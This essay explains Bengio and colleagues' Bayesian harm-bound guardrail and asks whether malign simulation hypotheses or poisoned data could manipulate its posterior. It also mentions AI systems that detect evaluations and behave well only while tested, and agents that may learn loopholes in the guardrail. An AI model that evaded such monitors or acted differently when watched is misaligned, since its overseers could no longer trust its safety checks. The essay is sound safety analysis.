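# Bayesian harm bounds and simulation hypotheses: does a worst-case safety certificate survive a manipulated posterior?

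## What is a Bayesian guardrail, and how could a hypothesis manipulate it?

A Bayesian guardrail is a safety check that estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a fixed limit. The estimate comes from Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to many rival explanations of the evidence instead of settling on one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that, under stated conditions, such an estimate can with high probability stay at or above the true probability of harm, even though nobody knows which explanation is true.

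In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published an argument that raises a problem for any predictor of this sort. Some explanations of the evidence describe intelligent agents who produced it on purpose and want to influence whoever relies on the predictions. If the predictor gives those explanations much weight, the agents they describe can influence its answers.

### Theories and their weights

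A theory, or hypothesis, is a complete probabilistic account of how the predictor's observations arise. Its prior is its weight before any data are observed, and its posterior is its weight afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posteriors by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability of the observed data under that theory, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

A pump with a warning light could be sound or cracked, and we hold a theory for each case. The light comes on one day in ten if the pump is sound and four days in ten if it is cracked. Most pumps are sound, so the sound theory starts with a weight of 0.8 and the cracked theory with 0.2. Today the light comes on. Multiplying each weight by the probability of the light gives 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so after rescaling each theory holds 0.5. If the light comes on again tomorrow, the products are 0.05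 and 0.20, and the weights become 0.2 and 0.8, the reverse of where they started. The calculation uses only the priors and how well each theory fits the data.

For a guardrail, each theory must also give a probability of harm for each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues represent harm by a variable H that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. In their simplest setting an agent in state s considers an action a. A theory τ gives probabilities for the next state s′, a separate specification gives the chance that each such state counts as harmful, and the harm probability is the sum

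P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ P_τ(s′ | s, a) · P_harm(H = 1 | s′)

over all the possible next states. For the pump, a might be running it at full pressure and the harmful state a burst pipe. Developers need not write out a list of forbidden outcomes. They do need some process that yields information about harm, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work, and if a safety rule in ordinary language has several readings, the posterior can carry that uncertainty as well.

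### Averaging or taking the worst

The guardrail now has one harm estimate per theory, but it needs a single number to compare with its threshold C. The obvious choice is the average of the estimates, weighted by each theory's posterior probability, but this has a flaw. Bengio and colleagues explain it by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one.

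Averaging the members' estimates works if most of them are close to the estimate from the member with the correct theory. Suppose nine of ten members estimate the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth estimates it at 30%. The average is about 3%, so with C at 5% the guardrail approves the action. If the tenth member has the correct theory, the action carries six times the permitted risk.

The alternative is to use only the highest estimate of the probability of harm given by any hypothesis under consideration. The correct hypothesis is one of them, so the highest estimate cannot be lower than the true probability of harm. If the highest estimate is below C, the true probability is also below C, and we can conclude this without knowing which hypothesis is correct.

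The drawback is that a single theory predicting disaster from every action can now block them all. Real theories also differ greatly in plausibility, and there may be infinitely many of them, including some that predict disaster whatever is done. Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict which theories count. In their main version, the guardrail takes the highest harm estimate within a plausible set, which contains every theory whose posterior weight is at least a fraction alpha of the combined weight of itself and all likelier theories. Lowering alpha admits more theories. The resulting number is a harm bound, or certificate, provided that the true theory is in the set, and their theorems give conditions under which it very probably is.

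### Where the proposal came from

The proposal dates from Bengio's February 2024 blog post *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Bengio, a deep learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, was worried about AI systems that are confidently wrong. Ordinary training tends to pick one explanation that fits the data and ignore others that fit equally well, including some that may predict a catastrophe. He proposed keeping all the plausible hypotheses and rejecting an action if any of them predicted that it would cause major harm. The hypotheses could be computer programs of any length, with a prior that favours short ones by giving a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L. Every extra bit halves the prior weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the shorter one's weight.

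Bengio also considered what would happen if a neural network only approximated the posterior. He worried that the network might miss the hypothesis that predicts the harm. Spurious hypotheses did not worry him, because they could at worst make the system too cautious as long as the correct hypothesis was still included. This is reasonable for a guardrail that takes the worst case, provided that condition holds.

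The guardrail paper adapts a theorem from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) to show that the true theory very probably stays in the plausible set, and derives its main harm bound from that result. The 2021 paper presents a program that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The program deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take, and assigns the remaining probability to asking the demonstrator what to do. In an online post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Cohen was already describing this work as protection against predictions that a "mesa-optimizer", a goal-seeking process arising inside a learned model, might have corrupted. He advised asking for help whenever plausible models disagree.

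Bengio, Cohen and five co-authors released the guardrail paper as a preprint in August 2024, and the published version followed in July 2025 in the proceedings of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. In a post that accompanied the preprint, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio explained why he wanted a check at run time, while the system is in use, and did not think testing beforehand was enough. Tests are spot checks. A bad result shows that something is wrong, but a good result may only show that the testers did not try the right thing, or that conditions in the laboratory differ from those outside. Worse, an AI system might recognise a test and behave well for as long as it lasts. By 2026 this was no longer speculation: Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, could cite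 evidence of systems that detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. (That paper develops the Scientist AI, a predictor without goals of its own that approximates a Bayesian posterior and can serve as a guardrail.)

Nobody can test every possible input, but a run-time guardrail only has to assess the action being proposed. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that if a neural network makes the estimates, the agent proposing the actions may learn to find loopholes in it. Better approximation could in principle close those loopholes. Christiano's argument is harder to address because it applies even to a predictor that computes the posterior exactly.

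### Theories with agents in them

A simulation hypothesis is a theory on which agents running a simulation produce the predictor's data and may change what comes next. On such a theory, the warning light comes on because a computer is imitating a pump. As long as the imitation is exact, the light is as likely to come on as it would be with a real pump, so Bayes' rule multiplies the weights of the simulation hypothesis and the true theory by the same number every day, and their ratio stays at the prior odds. If the simulation hypothesis starts with a tenth of the true theory's weight, it still has a tenth after ten thousand days of exact imitation, and it can still predict a different result when somebody runs the pump at full pressure. Although an engineer would dismiss the simulation hypothesis, a predictor that judges theories only by how well they explain its data can discount it only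 through a low prior.

A simulation hypothesis is malign if its predictions depend on agents in it who want to influence whoever uses the predictor. Other simulation hypotheses are harmless, such as one in which the simulators are historians who never interfere. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), a written-out version of Christiano's argument, shows how a malign hypothesis could get onto the list. Xu considers a predictor that weighs all programs by length, favoring shorter ones, and has to guess what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the surroundings. Another runs the whole universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. A third runs a quite different universe, whose inhabitants have reason to simulate ours, and reads the typing off their simulation. If that universe has simple enough laws, the third program could be the shortest.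 Its inhabitants may have values unlike ours, which would give them a motive to alter the simulation when the prediction will sway a decision.

To use a theory, the predictor has to work out what would happen if it were true. Here that means working out what the agents would do, even if they don't exist outside the theory.

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a story in which humanity has an honest oracle and is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilisation. The humans ask how likely their President is to approve of the outcome ten years later if they fight, and if they give in to the aliens' demands. War is the better choice by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulations of an oracle facing such a decision take few resources to run, that they probably far outnumber real cases, and that it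 is therefore probably in one. It also concludes that the simulators' values are likely to be closer to the aliens' than to humanity's. Such simulators would show it a contented President if it favoured surrender and a regretful one if it favoured war. Its sincere forecast therefore favours surrender, even though nobody has lied to it or altered its records.

Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this. Matolcsi himself doubts that it will make a practical difference any time soon. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, call Christiano's reasoning the "Cartesian Demon Argument", after Descartes' worry that a demon had staged everything he saw. They reject it because they think such hypotheses are too complicated to earn much weight. They also note that Christiano regards his argument as only possibly correct for the AI systems people will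 actually build. Cohen also co-wrote the guardrail paper, so at least one of its authors knows the objection well and is not much troubled by it.

### Poisoned data and malign hypotheses

A more familiar way to manipulate a Bayesian predictor is to tamper with its data. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero, 2025) shows that an attacker can steer a posterior towards a chosen target just by deleting some true observations and copying others, and can corrupt selected conclusions while barely disturbing the rest. In the pump example, the two theories stand at 0.5 each after one day with the light on. Entering that day's record twice moves them to 0.2 and 0.8, exactly as if the light had come on two days running, though every entry describes something that happened. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (2026)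 combines deletion and copying in one scheme, in which the attacker gives each observation a weight. A weight of zero deletes the observation, one keeps it, and anything above one replicates it.

Large language models, which are not Bayesian predictors in this strict sense, can also be poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They found that an attacker needs nearly the same number of malicious documents regardless of the dataset's size. This is a concern for any guardrail trained on text from the internet.

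But the guardrail proposal assumes that the data have not been poisoned. Bengio assumed in 2024 that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous, and the 2026 Scientist AI paper requires that nobody has curated the observations adversarially. If someone has tampered with the dataset, the proofs do not apply, and the certificate clearly guarantees nothing.

Malign hypotheses are compatible with all of these assumptions. Even if every record is authentic, the true theory has a positive prior, and the arithmetic is correct, much of the posterior weight can still be on theories in which an imagined agent chose the next prediction for its effect on the reader. If the expected harm from a dangerous action is close to zero under those theories, their weight pulls down the posterior average. The worst plausible estimate seems more robust, since adding a low number to a set cannot lower its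 maximum. But it protects against harm only if the true theory is still in the plausible set, and whether a theory is included depends on how much weight the likelier ones have. Does the certificate still hold if much of the posterior weight is on malign hypotheses?

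## What do the harm bounds prove, and on what conditions?

Bengio and colleagues prove three harm bounds. One holds only for independent and identically distributed data, meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. Their main bound, the highest harm estimate in the plausible set, holds for any data, as does a cruder bound they derive along the way. Each proof consists mostly of showing that the true theory keeps enough posterior weight for its harm estimate to count, and the bound then follows in a line or two.

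### Independent data

Suppose the pump is cracked and the warning light comes on four days in ten, whatever happened the day before. Each day with the light on multiplies the odds of the cracked theory over the sound one by 0.4/0.1 = 4. Each day with the light off multiplies them by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Over ten typical days, four with the light on and six with it off, the odds grow by a factor of 4⁴ × (2/3)⁶, or about 22. Within a month the sound theory has lost almost all its weight.

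Proposition 3.1 of the guardrail paper extends this to any countable list of distinct theories (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). If the true theory is on the list with a positive prior, then with probability one its posterior approaches 1 as observations accumulate. So from some Nth observation onwards, the true theory has more posterior weight than any other.

The proof relies on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. Doob assumed that the true theory is drawn at random from the prior, and showed that the posterior then converges on it, except perhaps for a set of theories whose combined prior is zero. Statisticians have long been unhappy with that exception. As *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) explains, the theorem gives no way to tell whether a particular theory belongs to the exceptional set, or how large the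 set is. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on a single theory. Doob's theorem still applies, but the posterior converges on the truth only if that theory is true. A countable list of theories removes the difficulty, because a theory with a positive prior cannot belong to a set whose combined prior is zero.

The theories have to be distinct because the posterior can't concentrate on one of two theories that give every observation the same probability. So for independent data, the proposition rules out a perfect imitation of a pump by assumption.

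### The most cautious theory that is still likely

For independent data, the guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm estimate for the proposed action and finds the theory τ̃ with the largest product. The bound is τ̃'s harm estimate alone. According to Proposition 3.3, this estimate is at least the true probability of harm from the Nth observation onwards.

The proof is short. Write w(τ) for the posterior of a theory, f(τ) for its harm estimate and τ* for the true theory. After N observations,

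w(τ*) · f(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) · f(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) · f(τ*).

The left-hand inequality holds because the true theory now has the highest posterior, and the right-hand one because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by the positive w(τ*) gives f(τ̃) ≥ f(τ*). The same N works for every action because it depends only on the posteriors.

The proposition proves that N exists but gives no formula for it, so nobody knows its value. An engineer looking at the posterior cannot tell whether the leading theory is true or is a false one that has not yet lost its lead. The wait can also be very long. If the light comes on 40 days in a hundred and a rival theory predicts 41, evidence against the rival builds up so slowly that the odds take about 14,500 typical days, or forty years, to move by a factor of twenty.

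The bound can fail before N. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.2 and gives a 30% chance of harm, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.8 and gives a 10% chance. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.06 and 0.08, so the guardrail uses the false theory's estimate of 10%. If more data raise the true theory's posterior to 0.6, the products become 0.18 and 0.04, and the guardrail uses the correct estimate of 30%.

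After N, though, the guardrail could use the theory with the highest posterior, since that is the true one. Multiplying the posterior by the probability of harm matters mainly before N, when it gives some protection but not a full guarantee. Because τ̃ has the largest product at every stage, its estimate of harm is never less than the true probability times w(τ*)/w(τ̃). In the failing case, this minimum is a quarter of 30%, or 7.5%, and the reported 10% is above it. The protection weakens as a false theory's weight grows relative to the true one's.

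### Data that depend on the past

Bengio and colleagues call the assumption of independent data unrealistic. It plainly is for a guardrail, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. Their general setting therefore lets the probability a theory gives each observation depend on everything that came before. For example, a crack could widen with every day of use, or the light could behave differently after a repair. This setting also no longer requires the theories to be distinct.

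This freedom means that the true theory may never become the most probable one. A simulation hypothesis that has a higher prior than the true theory and makes exactly the same predictions will always have a higher posterior too, so we can't count on an N after which the true theory is the most probable. Bengio and colleagues instead prove that the true theory's posterior probably never falls far below its prior.

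They do it by following the inverse of that posterior. Let D_t be the first t observations, and let

W_t = 1 / P(i* | D_t),

so that a high W means a low posterior for the truth. In the pump example the cracked theory has a prior of 0.2, which gives W a starting value of 5. If the light comes on, the posterior rises to 0.5 and W drops to 2. If it stays off, the products are 0.72 for the sound theory and 0.12 for the cracked one, so the cracked theory's posterior falls to one seventh and W rises to 7. Suppose the pump is in fact cracked. The light then comes on with probability 0.4, and the expected value of W tomorrow is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, exactly where it started.

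This is no accident of the numbers. By Bayes' rule, if the next observation is z, then

W_{t+1} = Σ_j P(j | D_t) · P_j(z | D_t) / [P(i* | D_t) · P_{i*}(z | D_t)],

where the sum runs over all the theories j, and P_j(z | D_t) is the probability that theory j gives to z. To find the expected value, we weight each possible z by its true probability, which is P_{i*}(z | D_t), and add up. That factor cancels the same factor in the denominator, and what remains is

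E[W_{t+1} | D_t] ≤ Σ_j P(j | D_t) · [Σ_z P_j(z | D_t)] / P(i* | D_t) = 1 / P(i* | D_t) = W_t.

The inner sum equals one because each theory's probabilities for the next observation add up to one, and so do the posteriors. The sign is "at most" rather than "equals" because some observations may be impossible under the true theory. Rival theories that give those observations some probability have less left for the observations that can occur, so the true theory's posterior rises on average. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value a supermartingale.

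The calculation assumes only that each rival theory's probabilities sum to one. It therefore holds however complicated the rivals are and whatever they describe, including agents who have studied every earlier observation and chosen their next prediction to mislead whoever reads it. To gain on the true theory when one outcome occurs, a rival has to give that outcome more probability than the true theory does, so it must give less to some other outcome. The true theory fixes how often each outcome occurs, and at those frequencies the rival's gains and losses cancel. This is the main reason to think the certificate might survive malign hypotheses.

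The rival theories and their priors must be fixed before the data arrive. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (Kirschner, Krause and colleagues, 2025) shows that the supermartingale property is lost when the true theory is compared with whichever theory fits the data best in hindsight, because a theory chosen after the fact may fit well only by luck. A developer who added a theory after noticing how well it explained the records, and gave it a high prior, would break the proof in the same way.

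### A floor under the true theory

Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a stock on which nobody can expect to make money. Suppose you buy it at 10 and plan to sell if it ever reaches 200. If it had more than a 5% chance of reaching 200, you would get back more than 10 on average, even if the stock were worthless in every other case. Since no plan can do that, the chance is at most 5%.

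This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. For a supermartingale that is never negative, the probability of ever reaching a level λ is at most the starting value divided by λ. The older Markov's inequality gives the same limit, but only for a single moment chosen in advance.

W starts at 1/P(i*). Setting λ = 1/(δ · P(i*)) makes the limit equal to δ, and turning W back into a posterior gives Proposition 4.2: with probability at least 1 − δ,

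P(i* | D_t) ≥ δ · P(i*) for every t.

If a true theory has a prior of 0.1 and the failure probability is set at 0.05, W starts at 10 and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 200, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.005. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.005, however many observations the predictor makes.

A cleverer proof could not raise the floor by much, as a small construction in the guardrail paper shows. With the same numbers, suppose the true theory has one rival, whose prior is 0.9. The first observation is either 0 or 1. The true theory gives 1 a probability of 5%, and the rival gives it a probability of 100%. Both theories treat every later observation as a fair coin toss. If the first observation is 1, which happens 5% of the time, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there, because both theories predict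 the later observations equally well.

The 95% means that if the true theory generates the data, the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below the floor, which is different from the predictor being 95% confident. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, insist on this reading. They used nearly the same argument to estimate the contents of an urn from successive draws, tracking the ratio of the true answer's prior to its posterior, which is W multiplied by the constant P(i*). In one run, with 650 green balls and 350 red, they could conclude after 61 draws, at 95% confidence, that green was in the majority. They call the prior a "working" prior because the guarantee holds for any prior that gives every possible answer some weight, although a bad one makes the conclusions less precise.

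The same goes for the guardrail. Its prior need not be sensible as a whole, because only P(i*), the prior weight on the true theory, enters the result. A prior that puts a lot of weight on absurd theories leaves less for the true one and so lowers the floor.

### From the floor to a bound

The floor yields a harm bound at once. If P(i* | D_t) is at least δ · P(i*), then dividing the first by the second gives a number no smaller than one, and multiplying the true probability of harm by that number cannot reduce it. Replacing the true theory by whichever theory makes the result largest cannot reduce it either. This gives Proposition 4.3, the weak bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions, the true probability of harm is at most

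max_i [P(i | D_t) · f(i)] / (δ · P(i*)),

where f(i) is theory i's harm estimate. (Strictly, the maximum should be a supremum, since an infinite list may have no largest entry.)

The formula resembles the one for independent data but, importantly, needs no N. However, dividing by δ · P(i*) makes the bound far too loose, multiplying it by 200 in the running example. Suppose the true theory has 90% of the posterior and gives a 0.1% chance of harm. The product of the two is 0.0009, so the bound is at least 18%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold blocks an action that is almost certainly harmless. With less favourable numbers, the bound can exceed 100%, in which case it rules nothing out.

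The main bound avoids the division by using the floor in a different way. If the true theory's posterior probably never falls below 0.005, a guardrail that considers every theory above that level will probably consider the true one. The plausible set does this with a slightly more generous test. In symbols, with the theories ranked by posterior, highest first, the nth one is in the set if

P(nth theory | D_t) ≥ α · (sum of the posteriors of the first n theories).

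Suppose six theories have posteriors of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003, and the cutoff α is 0.004. The theory at 0.007 is in, since the first five posteriors sum to 0.997 and 0.4% of that is just under 0.004. The theory at 0.003 is out. Going down the ranking, the posteriors shrink while the running total grows, so once one theory fails the test all those below it fail too. A cutoff of 1 leaves only the top theory. (In their 2026 Scientist AI paper Bengio and colleagues use the letter α for something else, the rise in the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, at which that guardrail withholds a prediction.)

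Even if the list of theories is infinite, the plausible set is finite. Each new member must hold at least a fraction α of the running total that includes it, so it multiplies the total by at least 1/(1 − α). In the example, the total starts at 0.6 and grows by at least about 0.4% with each new member. Because the total can never pass 1, the set has at most 128 members. The guardrail therefore compares a finite number of harm estimates, which guarantees that there is a largest one.

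If α is smaller than δ · P(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior is always at least δ · P(i*) and therefore above α. Since the running total is never more than 1, the true theory then passes the test at every step. This is Proposition 4.4, a variant of the theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved for imitation learning. It immediately implies Proposition 4.5, the main harm bound, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions, the true probability of harm is at most the highest harm estimate in the plausible set.

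With P(i*) = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the floor is 0.005, so a cutoff of 0.004 is low enough. Suppose the true theory is the one whose posterior has fallen to 0.007, and that it gives a 30% chance of harm while the other five give 0.1%. The posterior average is about 0.3%, but the highest estimate in the plausible set is 30%, and a guardrail that uses the highest estimate blocks the action.

The failure probability covers the whole life of the system, however many actions the agent proposes, because the bounds can fail only if the true theory drops out of the set. But if the true theory does drop out, it may stay out, as the coin-toss construction suggests, and then every later bound may be too low.

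### How low must the cutoff be?

For a given cutoff α, the chance that the true theory ever leaves the plausible set is at most α/P(i*), where P(i*) is the true theory's prior. If α is 0.004, this bound is 4% for a prior of 0.1 and 40% for a prior of 0.01. For a prior of 0.004 or less, the proof guarantees nothing. The developers therefore need a lower limit on the true theory's prior, even though they cannot identify that theory. An estimate that is too low is safe, but it makes the guardrail more cautious.

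Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior, but say they can offer no general guidance on estimating that prior. They count the choice of α among the main weaknesses of their results, along with the need for a list of models that includes the true one. In their toy example, with about half a million candidate models, they set α to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the probability that the true one leaves the set is at most about five in a billion.

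They also suggest running the predictor on a first batch of data and using the resulting posterior as the prior for everything that follows. If many models disagree with the true one early on, the true model's weight grows quickly and the later guarantee can use a much higher cutoff. The weight grows slowly if most of the models behave almost exactly like the true one, which is a problem when the rival models are good simulations.

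Waudby-Smith and Ramdas avoid P(i*) altogether by comparing each theory with its own prior and keeping every theory whose posterior is more than δ times that prior. The same use of Ville's inequality shows that the true theory stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and nobody has to guess its prior. The severe drawback for a guardrail is that the set would also keep a theory with a prior of one in a trillion that predicts disaster from every action, if it fits the data as well as the truth does. The plausible set excludes such a theory because its posterior is tiny next to the total, which is why the guardrail needs α, and with it an estimate of P(i*).

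### The conditions

The conditions enter the proofs at different places, and not every bound needs all of them.

| Condition | Where the proofs use it | Bounds that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The true theory is on the list with a positive prior (realizability) | Doob's theorem covers it only then; in the supermartingale step, its probabilities cancel only if they are the ones that generate the data | All three |
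| The list of theories is countable | Doob's exceptions cannot include a theory with a positive prior; the general proofs sum over theories and rank them | All three |
| The theories are distinct | The posterior cannot converge on one of two theories with identical predictions | Independent data only |
| Observations are independent and identically distributed | Doob's theorem, in the form the paper uses | Independent data only |
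| Theories and priors are in place before the data | Convergence of the posterior; the expected value of W | All three |
| Posteriors are exact | The guardrail's ranking of theories, or its search for the largest product | All three |
| Each theory supplies a harm probability, and the true theory's is correct | The last step of each proof | All three |
| A lower limit on P(i*) | The divisor in the weak bound; the choice of α in the main bound | Weak and main |

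The bounds also place technical requirements on the space of observations, which are harmless if the possible observations are countable. Realizability is the most doubtful condition in the table, and without it the guarantee can fail outright.

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for any rich set of theories, so a real guardrail would have to estimate them, probably with a neural network. Bengio stresses that such estimates can approach the true posterior as computing power grows, even with limited data. Estimation errors can still break the guarantee. If the true theory's posterior is 0.006 and the network estimates it at 0.003, a cutoff of 0.004 wrongly excludes the theory. A developer who knew that the network never underestimated a posterior by more than a factor of ten could divide the cutoff by ten and keep the guarantee, provided that the estimates still summed to at most one.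 The hard part is establishing that limit on the network's error. Bengio and colleagues also warn that approximating the plausible set is much more difficult than approximating the posterior.

Kirschner and colleagues show that a guarantee of this type can survive approximation. Their test admits a theory that explains the data well enough compared with the average over the prior. That average is usually impossible to compute, so they replace it with a lower limit, which standard methods can supply. The lower limit makes the test easier to pass, so a poor approximation admits too many theories but still keeps the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. However, the method requires the exact probability of the data under each theory it tests. A network that guesses posteriors directly doesn't provide this, so the result is encouraging, but the guardrail can't simply adopt it.

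The harm probabilities are the least scrutinized part of the proofs. Each theory's posterior depends on how well the theory predicts the observations, but its harm estimates enter only at the end, as numbers the theory supplies. The proofs do not require anyone to have observed harm.

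## Why might simulation hypotheses carry much of the weight?

The main harm bound needs a cutoff below the true theory's prior, and the true theory gets only the prior weight left over from other theories. Christiano's 2016 post gives a reason to expect that simulation hypotheses leave it very little. The post concerns the universal prior, which covers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Bengio's first sketch of the guardrail suggested a prior of this kind, so Christiano's argument applies directly to that sketch.

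The argument is that some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent agents evolve. Some of these agents work out that predictors elsewhere weigh programs by length, find one whose answers matter, and reproduce its data. The program that describes their universe then accounts for the data as well as the program for ordinary physics does. It may even be shorter, because it may need fewer bits to specify which data to produce. The agents imitate the data faithfully until they reach a prediction they want to change.

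### Short programs with agents in them

The universal prior weights programs by length, regardless of how long they take to run. Simulating a universe from its first moment takes far more computation than simulating one room, but the program may be shorter because a universe can have a simple starting state, unlike a room full of people.

The shortest program may also be indirect. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu's write-up of the argument, illustrates this with an invented version of Python in which the programmer has to type every letter of a command ten times, except inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as a program, so the shortest way to write almost anything is to type each letter of exec ten times and put ordinary Python in quotation marks after it. Nearly every short program would therefore bypass any safety feature that the new language added.

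A universe with agents in it could be a detour of this sort. To estimate its length, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows another 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule that reads the output, such as sampling one cell at long intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range.

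The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Eight bytes describe an eight-by-eight block of cells, and nobody has shown that a pattern of that size can evolve into intelligent life. Xu's evidence is only that a pattern of 12 cells can copy itself in a related game.

But the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without hurting the argument much, because a malign hypothesis only has to be short compared with other programs that predict the same data equally well. Xu guesses that the data behind any important decision contain at least a million bytes of information. Any program that predicts them well is therefore long, and a thousand bytes for a universe is a small part of it. Most of the length is needed to specify this particular predictor's data once the universe is given.

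### How would the agents know what to send?

Every such program needs a rule that turns events in its universe into a string of output. Xu gives the example of a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. If we learned that somebody's predictor gave this program weight, we could influence the predictor by moving iron. This rule is too long for the program to get much weight, so agents would look for simpler rules, and could use many at once.

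The simulators would also need a motive. Christiano supposes that some civilisations care about what happens in other universes, and that changing an important decision there could be worth a small effort. Such attempts could be rare, since a 1% probability that a civilisation makes one adds only about 7 bits to the length of the hypothesis.

In 2021 Cohen, who later co-wrote the guardrail paper, replied to Christiano, objecting mainly that the agents could never discover their output rule. In his post, Christiano had described only loosely the idea of picking out places in a universe and a way to encode them. In Cohen's formal model, the rule is a separate part of the program with no effect on the simulated world, so the inhabitants cannot learn it from anything they observe. Cohen imagined a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of which might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing.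 That allows 3^80 possible rules, so the agents would lack about 127 bits of information that no amount of intelligence could supply. He added that agents would have a strong reason not to meddle if they believed their world would keep running only while its output matched somebody's data.

Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know their rule. The same inhabitants appear in a great many programs that differ only in how they produce output, and the scheme works if enough of these programs output the right string. A program that swaps every 0 for a 1 gets the past data wrong and is ruled out. A camera on Earth is also an arbitrary place to read data from, and nobody built it to be easy to find. Christiano supposed, with numbers he called arbitrary, that one output rule in 2^1000 reads a given camera while one in 2^600 reads the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced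 civilisation could control. He seems right that what matters is whether the agents can reach places that are easier to find than the camera, and not knowing their own rule doesn't prevent that.

Another objection is that no program can calculate the universal prior. The post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that agents inside a program cannot use this prior or simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could search for universes that rely on it. The usual reply is that they only have to understand such a predictor well enough to influence it, and that fast and slow algorithms can often solve the same problem. This is plausible, but to influence a real guardrail with limited computing power, the imagined agents would have to predict more efficiently than the guardrail does. Even a defender of the malign-prior argument has conceded that a predictor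 in that position is using its resources badly, and that the problem is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases.

### The cost of locating the data

To predict a sensor's readings from the laws of physics, a program also has to specify which sensor, on which planet, and how to turn its state into a string of bits. A simulation hypothesis has to specify where the agents broadcast and which of the many data streams they might imitate is the right one. A toy count with invented numbers shows how to compare the two.

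| Part of the program | Ordinary physics | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting conditions | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where the agents broadcast | none | 60 bits |
| Which data stream | 300 bits | 220 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 680 bits |

The simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter, and each bit doubles its relative weight, so the prior odds are 2^20, or about a million to one in its favour. If the agents' program needed 260 bits instead of 220 to pick out the data stream, the odds would be about a million to one against it. The prior odds also depend on the combined weight of all the simulation hypotheses, so a thousand programs of the same length would together count for about as much as one program 10 bits shorter.

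The data stream could take fewer bits to pick out by way of the agents for two reasons. First, ordinary physics contains a vast number of places to read data from, nearly all of them useless, and agents who want influence would imitate only data that feed important decisions. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important in this sense, which saves about 10 bits. Second, a program's length depends on the programming language in which the predictor measures it, and agents can concentrate on predictors whose language happens to give their own universe a short program. Xu puts the share of such predictors at between one in a million and one in a billion, which saves another 20 to 30 bits. If both guesses are right, the savings multiply the weight of the simulation hypothesis by a billion to a trillion.

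The saving depends on how unusual the target is. "The person who consults the predictor" is a short description of a single data stream if only one person in the universe ever consults one, but it narrows nothing down if everybody does. One contributor to the debate tried to use a count of this kind to show that the prior was mostly harmless, and ended up convinced that the first important use of it would be untrustworthy. They still thought the result was little more than a curiosity, because nobody can run the universal prior and practical approximations leave out what they cannot simulate.

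Cohen and Hutter object that the agents have to locate the predictor's data just like everyone else. When they choose a random important system to imitate, they also have to choose a place in it to read from, so they are correspondingly unlikely to hit on this predictor's data. A program could also draw from the agents' list of important systems directly, without any agents. It would make the same saving and contain nobody who might later change the predictions. Cohen and Hutter think this program is much shorter than one in which intelligent beings evolve and then decide to broadcast samples from the list.

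In the 2021 exchange, Cohen estimated how many bits the malign hypothesis needs: 18 for agents to emerge, 18 for the output not to start before they are ready, 40 for them to guess a usable output rule, 15 for the decision to imitate important data and 5 for the decision to deviate. The total is 96 bits, compared with 30 for the direct program. A gap of 66 bits would give the malign hypothesis about 10^−20 of the direct program's weight.

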